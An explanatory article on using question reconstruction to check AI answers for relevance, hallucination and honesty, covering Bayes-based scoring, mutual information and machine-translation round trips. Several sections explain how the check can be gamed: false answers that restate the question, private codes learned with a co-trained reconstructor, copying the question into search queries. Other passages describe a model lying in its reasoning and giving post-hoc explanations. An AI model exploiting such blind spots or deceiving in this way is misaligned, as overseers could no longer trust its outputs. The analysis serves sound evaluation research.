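# Can reconstructing the question from the answer serve as an honesty or faithfulness check?

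## What is the check, and what is it supposed to detect?

Question reconstruction checks an AI system's answer by having a language model infer the question from the answer alone, then comparing the inferred question with the real one. Researchers use the comparison to find irrelevant answers and hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims that a model states as fact. Some also use it to train models.

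Suppose somebody asks an assistant, "When does the Mill Street pharmacy open and close on Saturdays?" The assistant answers, "The Mill Street pharmacy opens at nine and closes at one on Saturdays." A second model, the reconstructor, receives only that answer and infers the question "What are the Saturday opening hours of the Mill Street pharmacy?" The reconstruction score, which measures how well the inferred question matches the original, is high because both questions ask for the same information. If the assistant had replied, "Many pharmacies keep shorter hours at the weekend," the reconstructor would probably have inferred a question about pharmacies in general, and the score would have been lower.

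If we change one word of the answer so that the assistant gives the closing time as six, the inferred question will very likely stay the same. A reconstructor that knows nothing about this shop cannot tell that six is wrong.

### Three ways of running it

The most direct version generates a question and measures its similarity to the original. Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, start from a prompt that holds sample questions with their answers. For the way back they swap the order within each pair, so that the samples run from answer to question, and put the answer under test at the end. One or more models then continue the pattern by writing a question. The procedure repeats this several times, in one variant with a rising temperature (the setting that controls how varied a model's output is). An embedding model turns every question into a vector, a list of numbers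 that lies close to the lists for texts of similar meaning. The score is

score = average over i of cos(E(q), E(q̂ᵢ))

where q is the real question, q̂ᵢ is the i-th inferred question, E gives the vector, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If the score falls below a chosen threshold, the method flags the answer as a hallucination. The thinking is that an invented answer has already drifted from the question, so the way back begins in the wrong place.

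Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, do this with a single attempt. Their prompt is "Infer a single instruction that would most plausibly generate the given response." They measure word overlap with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the inferred words that occur in the original) and recall (the share of the original words that occur in the inferred version). The two pharmacy questions above have eleven words each and share four, so their F1 is only 4/11, or about 0.36, although any reader would call them the same question. Wang and colleagues expect the method to work when a response is long and detailed enough for the question to be inferred from it, so they exclude one-word answers from their evaluation. They also exclude unsafe requests, where the right response is to refuse.

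Another version computes the reverse conditional p(q|a), the probability that a model assigns to the original question q given the answer a, instead of generating a new question. *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) does this in two ways. One prompts an ordinary model with words such as "Generate a question that would result in the following answer". The other trains a model from scratch on text in reverse order, so that answers come before questions and conclusions before introductions. Either model can then rank several candidate answers to the same question by how probable each answer makes the question.

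The remaining version recovers an entity instead of a question. Yang, Sun and Wan (2023), in *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*, take a passage about a person or thing, remove the name so that it doesn't give away the answer, and turn the rest into a query. A passage on Marie Curie would become something like "Which physicist, born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry?" If the model answers "Marie Curie", the passage passes. If the passage contains invented details, the query doesn't describe its subject accurately, and the model returns somebody else or nobody. In a variant, the model receives the details as a numbered list of requirements and reports what percentage of them its candidate meets. Only a match above 90 percent counts.

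This version relies on the reconstructor's knowledge of the world, whereas the pharmacy example needed only reading comprehension. The boundary is not sharp, though. One task from Yehuda and colleagues is to name the cast of a film, and a model has to know who played in the film to identify it from a list of actors. The check's usefulness depends more on whether the answer already contains the subject of the question. If it does, the reconstructor can succeed whatever else the answer says, a problem known as leakage.

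*Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (2024) points out that entity recovery has its own problem, because a question built from a fact may have several correct answers. For example, "Which pharmacy opens at nine on Saturdays?" is true of many pharmacies. The paper proposes breaking the text into small facts, each consisting of two entities and a relation, and testing whether a model can recover each component in turn.

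### Why overseers want such a check

Most ways of grading an answer require something to grade it against. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for search agents, which are models that look things up over several steps before answering. In specialised or fast-moving fields, correct answers to train them on are often too expensive or unavailable. Spending more would not always help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that answers questions about the weather from station reports that contain no measurement of sunshine. If the developers have no such measurement either, they cannot base their feedback on whether the AI's answers about sunshine are right.

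The overseer, by contrast, always has the question. Reconstruction lets the overseer compare two questions, which takes no expertise, instead of comparing an answer with the truth. It needs no reference answer or human labels. It also doesn't need access to the answering model's internals, so it works on commercial systems that return only text. (Computing p(q|a) requires probabilities only from the reconstructor, which the overseer can choose.) The idea of translating a text and then translating it back is older than these systems. An and colleagues name machine translation as one of their inspirations.

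Because of these attractions, the method is now used well beyond research on hallucination. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a version of it under the name "Response Relevancy". Wang and colleagues use the method as a reward, which is a score that a training procedure gives a model's outputs and adjusts the model to increase. Training pressure is the resulting push towards high-scoring outputs, including ones that nobody intended. An and colleagues also train on a reconstruction score. To limit leakage, they withhold the agent's final response from the reconstructor and mask the names in the agent's search queries.

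### What the score has to stand in for

People use the check to find out whether an answer is relevant, complete, true, faithful or honest. The pharmacy example shows that an answer can have some of these properties without the others. Assume that the pharmacy does open at nine and close at one.

Relevance fits the procedure best. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), which presents a toolkit for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents, calls an answer relevant if it "directly addresses the question in an appropriate way". It estimates relevance by generating questions from the answer, and states that the estimate ignores factuality. If a customer asks when the Mill Street pharmacy opens and closes on Saturdays, "The Mill Street pharmacy opens at nine on Saturdays" is relevant but incomplete. The score can reflect this kind of omission. The toolkit's documentation for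 its *Response Relevancy* metric gives a similar example, in which the question asks where France is and what its capital is. From the answer "France is in western Europe", a model generates questions about location only.

A complete answer can still be false. "The Mill Street pharmacy opens at nine and closes at six on Saturdays" covers everything the customer wanted to know, but it is false. Friedl and colleagues define an answer as truthful exactly when the value it reports is the actual value, regardless of the speaker's state of mind. *RESIN* (2026) presents a question-answering system whose evaluation includes the Ragas score, and says in describing the metric that "an incorrect answer can still be relevant".

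A true answer may still be unfaithful to its source. For example, the assistant might be given last year's notice, which lists the closing time as noon, and still answer "nine to one". That answer is correct, but the notice does not support it. If the assistant had copied the closing time from the notice, its answer would have been faithful but wrong. Es and colleagues define faithfulness in this sense, as the requirement that the claims in an answer follow from the supplied context. They score it separately, as the share of statements that the context supports.

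The meaning of "hallucination" also varies. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) contains two grading prompts that would label many answers differently. One counts any claim that the reference answer doesn't support as a hallucination, while the other requires a contradiction or a specific detail that is verifiably false. Yang and colleagues note that unsupported content can be correct and even useful, since it may come from the model's background knowledge rather than the source.

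Faithfulness has a second meaning, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives alongside the first. An explanation is faithful in this sense if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. Suppose a model replies "Nine to one, going by the notice on the door", and the notice is up to date. The notice supports the hours, but the model may have produced them from memory and attached the notice afterwards, in which case the reply misreports where they came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that confirms it. The output is the same whether the model used the document or answered from memory, so a reconstructor that sees only the output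 cannot distinguish the two cases.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers examined a model's internal computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60. When researchers asked how it had reached the sum, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The answer was right, but the explanation left out part of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the result, but not to mention every internal step.

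An answer can be dishonest even when the model gives a faithful account of how it produced it. For example, a model's visible reasoning might run "The notice gives one o'clock, but this customer wants to come at four, so I will tell her six", followed by the answer "It closes at six." The reasoning may accurately record how the model reached its answer, but the answer is still a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) mentions work that finds lies by reading a model's reasoning where it is available.

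Honesty, in the sense most common in AI research, is saying what one believes. *Truthful AI* (2021) separates it from being truthful, which is saying what is true, and from being "undeluded", which is believing what is true. So a model that wrongly believes the closing time is six is honest when it says six. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) classes that case as incompetence and keeps "dishonesty" for statements that the system itself assesses as false. It adds that the concept has no operational meaning where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. Ren and colleagues give it one by treating as a belief whatever a model answers consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. As with Berlin, a reconstructor has only the sentence to work from, so it cannot tell an honest mistake from a lie when both are worded the same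 way.

### Evasive answers

Some dishonesty does leave traces in the wording. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) discusses a case from the linguistics literature. John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Mary believes what she said, but Nejati-Mehr and colleagues call her dishonest. They tie honest speech to the philosopher Paul Grice's Cooperative Principle, under which speakers should contribute what the conversation requires, which includes being informative and relevant. They class deliberate irrelevance as evasion, a form of dishonesty. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, record evasive replies separately and do not count them as lies.

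The disagreement affects what a low reconstruction score would mean. A reconstructor would plausibly infer "How is Valentino?" from Mary's reply, which is not what John asked. This mismatch points to a real fault on the wider account of honesty, but on the narrower one it shows only that she changed the subject. If she had said "No, I haven't seen Valentino this week", she would have been lying on either account, but the reconstructor would have easily recovered John's question.

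An evasive answer appears to respond but does not supply what the questioner wanted. Research on political interviews divides evasion into finer categories. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) uses a scheme in which dodging means ignoring the question, deflection means starting on topic and then moving to a different point, and a general answer lacks the specificity the question called for. *PolERo* (2026), a study of evasion in Romanian politics, uses a taxonomy that separates dodging and deflection from "clear non-replies", in which speakers openly decline to answer, admit ignorance or ask for clarification.

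Implementations of the Ragas score are less discriminating. The prompt reproduced in GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy* tells the reconstructor to mark an answer as noncommittal if it is "evasive, vague, or ambiguous", and gives "I don't know" as an example. In AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, the final score is zero if every generated question comes back with that mark. An assistant that has no information about the Mill Street pharmacy and honestly says so therefore gets the same score as one that dodges the question.

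## What does a reconstruction score measure?

A reconstruction score measures how strongly an answer points to one question over others. Bayes' rule makes this precise and shows how an answer's truth can affect the score.

### From Bayes' rule to a ranking of answers

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a question q once the answer a is known:

p(q|a) = p(a|q) · p(q) / p(a)

Here p(a|q) is the probability of that answer to that question, p(q) is the probability that somebody asks the question at all, and p(a) is the probability of the answer averaged over all possible questions. When an overseer compares several answers to one question, p(q) is the same for all of them and cannot affect their order. Ranking the answers by p(q|a) is therefore the same as ranking them by

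p(a|q) / p(a)

The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information of the question and the answer. It is positive if the answer is more likely given this question than in general, zero if it is equally likely, and negative if it is less likely.

Dividing by p(a) corrects for how common an answer is. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed, but a language model gives it little probability because "bathtub" is a much more common way to express the idea. Holtzman and colleagues point out that, for a fixed question, the resulting ratio after dividing by p(a) ranks the options exactly as the probability of the question given the answer does. They call scoring by that reverse probability "scoring-by-premise".

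In their main experiments, they estimated the ratio in the forward direction, dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt. With the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, this raised accuracy on the OpenBookQA science questions from 33.2 to 58.0 percent, but lowered it from 73.5 to 63.3 percent on ARC-Easy, which contains grade-school science questions. One possible reason for the drop is that an answer's general plausibility is sometimes useful evidence, and the division removes it.

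The ratio also lowers the rank of replies that would fit almost anything. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a dialogue model on film subtitles and found that it preferred "I don't know" to "Twenty-five" as a reply to "How old are you?" They replaced the usual score with

(1 − λ) log p(a|q) + λ log p(q|a)

where λ sets how much the reverse direction counts. On Twitter conversations, reranking candidate replies with this score raised the number of distinct two-word sequences per generated word from 0.107 to 0.270. They also tried penalising log p(a) directly, which is the same thing on paper. In practice this penalised fluent sentences along with dull ones, and the model tended to select ungrammatical replies. An answer that nobody would give to any other question has the highest possible ratio, even if hardly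 anybody would give it to this question either.

When a reconstructor computes p(q|a), Bayes' rule relates the result to the reconstructor's own estimates of how people answer questions. The answering model may behave quite differently. Truth can enter the formula only through p(a|q), which will usually be high for correct answers if the reconstructor learned from text in which most people answer correctly.

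### Three questions about cities

Suppose people ask a model only three questions, equally often. The table gives the probability of each answer to each question. The last column gives the score p(q|a) for the question about Australia's capital, from a reconstructor that uses these exact probabilities.

| Answer | Capital of Australia | Largest city of Australia | Capital of New Zealand | Score for "capital of Australia" |
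|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.14 |
| "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Wellington | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Auckland | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| I don't know | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

Because the questions are equally likely, each score is the answer's probability in the first column divided by the sum across its row. For "Canberra" that is 0.79/0.80, or 0.99. For the single word "Sydney" it is 0.15/1.09, or 0.14. "I don't know" gets 0.05/0.15, or 0.33, which is the chance of guessing the question without seeing an answer. Its pointwise mutual information is therefore zero.

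The check catches "Sydney" because the reconstructor infers a different question, one that "Sydney" answers correctly. The full sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" makes the same false claim, but its wording reveals the original question, since no other question on the list could have produced it. It scores 1.00, slightly more than the correct answer.

"Auckland" is a false answer to the question about New Zealand's capital, and it doesn't repeat any of the question's wording. Yet its score for that question is also 1.00, because no other question on the list has Auckland as an answer. If we add a fourth equally likely question, about New Zealand's largest city, and "Auckland" has a probability of 0.94 there, its score for the capital question drops to 0.10/1.04, or about 0.10. So the check catches a false answer only if the reconstructor's candidate questions include one that the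 answer fits better.

The other question must also be common enough. If people asked for Australia's capital nine times as often as for its largest city, the score of "Sydney" for the capital question would rise from 0.14 to 0.59. "Sydney" would still score below "Canberra", but it would pass a threshold of 0.5.

Methods that compare wording shrink the differences further. Given "Sydney", a reconstructor that writes its single best guess would produce "What is the largest city of Australia?" This shares five words with the original question, "What is the capital of Australia?", so the word-overlap score of Wang and colleagues is 10/13, or 0.77. "Canberra" would score 1. The correct answer still scores higher, but by 0.23 instead of 0.85.

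### When reverse scoring removes an error

Yerram and colleagues analyse what happens if a developer adjusts an answering model to favour answers with a high reverse score, while limiting how far it may move from its original behaviour. The best adjusted model gives each answer a probability proportional to

p(a|q) · p(q|a)^α

where α grows as the limit loosens. If the developer rewards the model's own forward probability instead, the result is proportional to p(a|q)^(1+α), which only makes likely answers likelier. The difference matters when the model's favourite answer is wrong. Suppose that the model in the example preferred "Sydney" to "Canberra" as the capital, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.34. The forward reward would strengthen this mistake. With the reverse reward and α = 1, the two products are about 0.23 for "Sydney" and 0.33 for "Canberra", so the correct answer moves ahead.

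With the original probabilities and α = 4, the false full sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" rises from 1 percent to 1.3 percent, because the reverse score does not penalize it. "Sydney" alone falls from 15 percent to less than 0.01 percent, and "I don't know" falls from 5 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

Yerram and colleagues also prove that, in a toy model, reverse scoring can remove a whole class of errors. Questions and answers are strings of words, and each question is linked to its correct answers. The forward model sometimes gives a correct answer to a neighbouring question instead, one that differs from the original by a single word. The reverse model can likewise mistake an answer for one that differs by a single word. If the correct answers to neighbouring questions always differ by more than one word, the adjusted model gives only correct answers. This is because the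 forward model's wrong answers are correct answers to neighbouring questions, so they differ too much from the original question's correct answers for the reverse model to link them to that question.

The theorem's conditions exclude many ordinary errors. It does not cover answers as short as "Canberra" and "Sydney", because they differ by only one word. It also assumes that every false answer correctly answers some neighbouring question. The false statement that the Mill Street pharmacy closes at six need not correctly answer any question. It differs from the truth by one word, so the reverse model in the proof would still give the original question some probability. The theorem still holds only because its forward model never produces such an answer. Yerram and colleagues call their assumptions stylised and say they may not hold in practice.

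### Averaging over many questions

Pointwise mutual information concerns one question and one answer. Its average over all the pairs that occur is the mutual information of questions and answers:

I(Q;A) = H(Q) − H(Q|A)

H(Q), the entropy of the questions, measures the uncertainty about which question somebody asked. H(Q|A) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the answer. In the city example, three equally likely questions have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The answers leave 0.32 bits of uncertainty on average, so they carry about 1.27 bits of information about the question.

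An and colleagues use this quantity to justify training search agents on reconstruction. They propose that a good record of searches losslessly encodes the question's intent. If A stands for the record instead of the answer, H(Q|A) would then be zero. Training does not change H(Q), so raising the mutual information is the same as raising the average log probability of the question given the record. An agent could also raise this probability by copying the question into its searches, which An and colleagues call a degenerate solution.

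Computing the true p(q|a) would require knowing how often the answering model gives every possible answer to every possible question. A real reconstructor supplies an approximation, r(q|a). Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, show that any such approximation gives a lower bound:

I(Q;A) ≥ H(Q) + average of log r(q|a)

In the proof, I(Q;A) by definition equals H(Q) plus the average of log p(q|a). Replacing p with r cannot raise that average, because the average of log p − log r is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between probability distributions that is never negative. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) states in its own short proof that the two sides are equal only if r matches the true distribution p almost everywhere.

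A low average score can therefore occur because the answers carry little information about the questions or because the reconstructor infers the questions poorly. Suppose a reconstructor reproduces the common misconception that Sydney is Australia's capital and, given "Sydney", assigns probability 0.6 to the capital question and 0.4 to the largest-city question. If its other probabilities are exact, the bound falls from 1.27 to 1.03 bits although the answers are the same. The false answer "Sydney" to the capital question would also score 0.6 instead of 0.14.

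Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, note that H(Q) is often unknown. The bound's absolute value then can't be computed, but we can still compare how much information different outputs carry about the same inputs. They also analyse a method that estimates mutual information by distinguishing the true partner from the others among K candidates. Its estimate cannot exceed log K, so with three candidate questions it is at most 1.58 bits, however informative the answers are. The choice of candidates matters too, because the answer "Sydney" could be matched to the question about the capital if the list did not include the question about the largest city.

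### A false answer for every question

Mutual information depends on whether answers distinguish questions, regardless of what the answers mean. Poole and colleagues describe it as "reparameterization-invariant", which implies that relabeling the answers one-to-one leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a model names Wellington as Australia's capital, Canberra as Australia's largest city, and Sydney as New Zealand's capital. Every answer is false, but each is different, so a reconstructor that has learned the pattern recovers all three questions without error. The mutual information is 1.58 bits, the maximum, compared with 1.27 for the mostly truthful model in the table. The same argument works for any number of questions, as long as no two get the same answer.

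With the table's probabilities, a reconstructor that keeps its ordinary knowledge would score only 0, 0.01 and 0 on the three actual questions. The false answers carry full information about the questions, but they would score badly because they conflict with what this reconstructor has already learned about cities.

The method that Barber and Agakov propose for increasing mutual information can remove this safeguard. It alternates between adjusting the answering model so that a fixed reconstructor succeeds more often, and adjusting the reconstructor to fit the outputs of a fixed answering model. If the answering model already uses the false labels, the second step trains the reconstructor to decode them. Both models then score perfectly, and the objective does not favour returning to the true labels. Experiments have found private codes, in which wording carries information to a particular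 reconstructor regardless of its ordinary meaning. An and colleagues use a fixed reconstructor, which at least prevents it from learning new meanings during training.

Even with a fixed and well-informed reconstructor, a false answer can score well if its wording leaks the question. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, but the reconstructor can still recover the question "What is the capital of Australia?" from it.

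A related difficulty in translation research, called the alignment problem, occurs when a forward translator mistranslates a sentence and a backward translator turns the mistranslation back into the original. Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Learning*, study training on such round trips and state that it cannot detect this problem. They argue that the problem is rare because both translators have to be wrong and their errors have to cancel out. If each is wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 4 percent of the time, and the original sentence returns in only some of those cases. The problem is more likely if the two translators' errors tend to occur together.

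A wrong answer can pass a reconstruction check even when the reconstructor makes no mistake. From "Sydney is the capital of Australia," the reconstructor correctly infers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Back-translation is different because a wrong translation differs in meaning from the original, so a competent backward translator exposes the error.

### Correct answers that fit many questions

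It can also be impossible to reconstruct the question from a correct answer. "42" correctly answers both "What is six times seven?" and "What is the atomic number of molybdenum?" The information that answers carry about questions can't exceed the entropy of the answers, which is at most one bit if every answer is "yes" or "no". Picking out one question from a thousand equally likely ones takes about ten bits.

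But a low score does not always mean a wrong ranking. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely yes-or-no questions, half with the correct answer "yes", and a reconstructor that gives each one a 90 percent chance of being answered correctly. It gives "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" a probability of 0.0018 after "yes" and 0.0002 after "no". The correct answer scores nine times higher, but both scores are close to zero, and a reconstructor that had to write out a question would almost never produce the real one. The false reply "No, Canberra is not the capital of Australia" would score close to 1, far above the correct "yes". Comparing a short answer with a long one mostly rewards the long one for containing the question.

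Longer responses reduce the ambiguity but don't always remove it. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to recover prompts from responses by predicting text backwards. Sampling the model repeatedly produces different plausible prompts for the same response. The paper presents this variety as an advantage, but it can cause errors in a check that compares one inferred question with the original. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which treats prompt recovery as a search for an input that reproduces a known output, reports that the output text alone may not contain enough information to identify the original input. Recovery is also harder when responses are sampled, because the same prompt can produce different responses.

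In principle, the reward that Wang and colleagues use is a probability-weighted average over all the questions that the response could have come from. They replace this average with the score for the most probable question, stating the assumptions that nearly all the probability lies close to one question and that small changes in its wording hardly affect the similarity score. A detailed response may satisfy both conditions, but "Yes" leaves the probability spread over countless questions, and the most probable one is usually not the one that was asked.

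An honest "I don't know" has the same problem. In the city example, it carried no information about the question. If the model said it mainly to obscure questions, the reconstructor could infer that the question was obscure, but not which question it was.

### The same limit in image restoration

Image restoration is an inverse problem in which a method has to recover an original image from a blurred or incomplete measurement. One way to check the restored image is to degrade it in the same way and compare the result with the measurement. The measurement corresponds to the question, and the restored image to the answer.

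*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) adds two kinds of error to restored brain scans, some designed to change the measurement and others designed to leave it unchanged. In the altered regions, errors designed to change the measurement produced a mismatch with it of 0.039, compared with 0.006 for ordinary restorations. Errors designed to leave it unchanged produced a mismatch of only 0.003, although their image error was 0.041, nearly twice the 0.022 of ordinary restorations. A check against the measurement would have rated these false scans better than the ordinary ones. The paper concludes that detecting such errors requires the true image or knowledge of the subject.

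A better restoration model might not solve the problem. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) show in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* that false details can arise because several realistic images fit the same measurement. They prove that when a method's outputs are realistic and agree with the data, a false detail can appear only if it barely affects the measurement. The reconstructor likewise cannot detect a wrong closing time for the pharmacy.

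## What did machine translation learn from working backwards?

Machine translation has worked backwards in two ways. Developers score candidate translations by how well each one predicts the source sentence, and evaluators translate a text into another language and back to see what changes. Backward scoring has produced measurably better translations, though mostly in combination with other scores. Round trips can rank whole systems fairly well but are much less reliable for single sentences.

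### The noisy channel model

Suppose a system has to translate a German sentence x into English, and y is a candidate translation. By Bayes' rule, the most probable translation is the y that maximizes p(x|y) · p(y). Brown and colleagues used this approach for statistical machine translation in 1993. It is called the "noisy channel" approach, a term from communication theory, because the system treats the German sentence as an English sentence garbled in transmission and looks for the most likely original.

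The factor p(x|y) comes from a backward model, which translates from English to German, and p(y) comes from a language model, which estimates how likely a sentence is in English. The invented figures below show why the system needs both. The source sentence is "Ich habe großen Hunger" ("I am very hungry").

| Candidate | Backward model | Language model (per million) | Product (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
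| I am very hungry | 0.30 | 2 | 0.6 |
| I have great hunger | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| I am hungry | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |

The backward model alone would rank "I have great hunger" highest, because a word-for-word rendering is the easiest to turn back into German. The language model alone would rank "I am hungry" highest, because it is the most common sentence, although it leaves out "großen". Only the product of the two scores is highest for the right translation. Like any reverse score, p(x|y) doesn't measure how plausible y is in general, so the language model has to supply that.

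If all the models were exact, the product would rank translations just as the forward probability p(y|x) does. The method helps because real models make different mistakes and can learn from different data. Yu, Blunsom and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Neural Noisy Channel* that text in the target language alone is usually far more plentiful than translated sentence pairs. A language model can learn from all of that monolingual text.

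They also describe a weakness of forward models known as explaining away. A forward model writes a translation word by word, and the words it has already written may predict the next one so well that the model makes too little use of the source. The result reads smoothly but can omit part of the message. A backward model gives such a translation a low score because it must account for every word of the source.

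### What the backward score adds

Yu and colleagues tested this on Chinese–English translation with neural networks, using 184,000 sentence pairs and 4.3 million further English sentences. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Their forward model scored 23.33, and adding a language model did not change the score. The backward model combined with the language model and a correction for translation length scored 26.28. But a standard forward translator of a different design scored 25.27 when trained on the same sentence pairs, so the advantage over the best forward model was only about one point.

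The outputs include omissions that the backward model corrects. In one example, the forward model produced "the two sides may hold consultations on next week", omitting what the consultations were about. The noisy channel version restored "this issue". In another, the forward model left out the Chinese word for "investigation" when translating a sentence about the police.

The backward direction was not always better. When Yu and colleagues had models produce inflected forms of German nouns, the noisy channel model was right 78.13 percent of the time and the forward model 87.68 percent. Combining the two with a language model gave 90.94 percent.

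Later systems mostly used the backward model for reranking. Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, let a forward model write a list of complete candidate translations, usually 50. They then scored each one by

log p(y|x) + λ₁ log p(x|y) + λ₂ log p(y)

and kept the highest. The weights λ₁ and λ₂, which they tuned separately, set how much the backward model and the language model count. A single shared weight gave comparable results. The table gives their BLEU scores on four test sets. The first three contain news from WMT, an annual translation competition, and the last comes from a benchmark called IWSLT.

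| Scores used for reranking | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | German–English (IWSLT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward model only | 34.5 | 28.4 | 24.4 | 33.3 |
| Forward and backward | 35.1 | 28.3 | 24.8 | 34.0 |
| Forward and language model | 36.0 | 29.4 | 24.9 | 34.2 |
| Forward, backward and language model | 37.7 | 30.5 | 25.6 | 35.5 |
| Forward, right-to-left and language model | 36.8 | 30.0 | 25.4 | 34.9 |

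Adding the backward model alone changed the forward model's score by between −0.1 and 0.7 points. When a language model was already in use, adding the backward model raised the score by between 0.7 and 1.7 points. On German–English news, the backward model alone added 0.6 points and the language model alone added 1.5, but together they added 3.2. A plausible reason is that a heavily weighted language model favours fluent sentences that have lost content, and the backward model prevents this.

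The last row replaces the backward model with one that also translates forwards but writes the sentence from end to beginning. This gave much of the same improvement, though the backward model still did better on all four test sets, by only 0.2 to 0.9 points. So a good part of the gain seems to come from having a second, differently built model, and a smaller part from reversing the direction of translation.

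Reranking also depends on the candidates, since it can only choose among translations the forward model produced. On German–English validation data, increasing the list from 5 candidates to 100 raised the full method's score from 40.8 to 43.2, but raised the score of an ensemble of two forward models only from 40.1 to 40.3. Yee and colleagues found that the backward model helped much more when most of the translation was available than when it had to score an unfinished one.

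The method soon became common in competitions. *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (2019) calls it a key component of the winning WMT entries that year for translation between English and German and between English and Russian. In Facebook's Myanmar–English system, reranking 50 candidates raised validation scores from 32.5 to 35.2 in one direction and from 38.9 to 39.4 in the other. *NVIDIA NeMo Neural Machine Translation Systems for English-German and English-Russian News* (2021) describes reranking 15 candidates with the same method and reports no benefit from using several backward models instead of one.

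### Training on reconstruction

Reranking leaves the forward model unchanged, but other researchers put the backward direction into training. In *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction* (2016), a reconstructor is trained to recover the source sentence from the decoder's hidden states, the internal vectors the translator computes as it generates the translation. The paper uses the reconstruction score to measure adequacy, or how fully a translation conveys the meaning of the source. Training increases a weighted sum of the usual translation score and the reconstruction score.

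This reconstructor reads the hidden states, not the translation. Hidden states can hold information about the source that does not appear in the words, so a good reconstruction does not guarantee that the translation conveys everything in the source. Yu and colleagues note the same difference between this reconstructor and their own backward model, which works from the words.

The order of training can matter too. *English-Japanese Neural Machine Translation with Encoder-Decoder-Reconstructor* (2017) compares two versions of this design, one of which trains the translator and reconstructor jointly. The jointly trained version did worse in all four comparisons. In one English-to-Japanese comparison, it scored 26.04 and the other version scored 30.76.

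Dual learning, which He and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains on sentences that have no known translation. A forward model translates a sentence, a language model scores the translation for fluency, and a backward model scores how well the original can be recovered. Both scores serve as rewards for training the two translation models. The language model again keeps the intermediate text readable, but it cannot ensure that the text has the right meaning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a round trip fails to detect two translation errors that cancel each other out.

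The term "back-translation" can be confusing because it also refers to a way of making training data, which Sennrich and colleagues popularised in 2016. To train an English-to-German translator, a developer takes genuine German sentences, has another model translate them into English, and trains the translator to produce the genuine German from the machine-made English. The method does not compare anything with an original or score any translation. Even if the machine-made English is poor, the translator still learns to write real German sentences. The method's success is therefore no evidence that a round trip can detect bad translations.

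### Can a round trip measure quality?

People who cannot read the target language often translate a text back to check the translation. By the early 2000s, free translation websites had made this easy, and journalists and web designers often did it, although specialists warned against it. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, noted that hardly anyone had tested whether the specialists were right.

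Somers first tested whether round-trip translation could identify the best system. He ran four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free online systems and back again, which gave 20 pairs of forward and round-trip translations. He scored both with BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and found almost no correlation between the two sets of scores (−0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). Another measure of word overlap, the F-score, gave a correlation of 0.61, which Somers considered far too low to be useful. For two of the texts, the system with the best forward translation ranked fourth or fifth on the round trip.

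Somers then tested whether round trips could show which texts are hard to translate. He compared three easy texts, including *Goldilocks and the Three Bears* and some Canadian weather forecasts, with three hard ones. The forward scores separated the easy texts from the hard ones, but the round-trip scores made all six look about equally difficult. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.31 for BLEU and 0.59 for the F-score. Six texts are too few to establish much, but the results did not support the popular practice.

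He also questioned his own method because both measures reward matching words, even in a sentence that makes no sense, and he wanted to repeat the experiments with human ratings.

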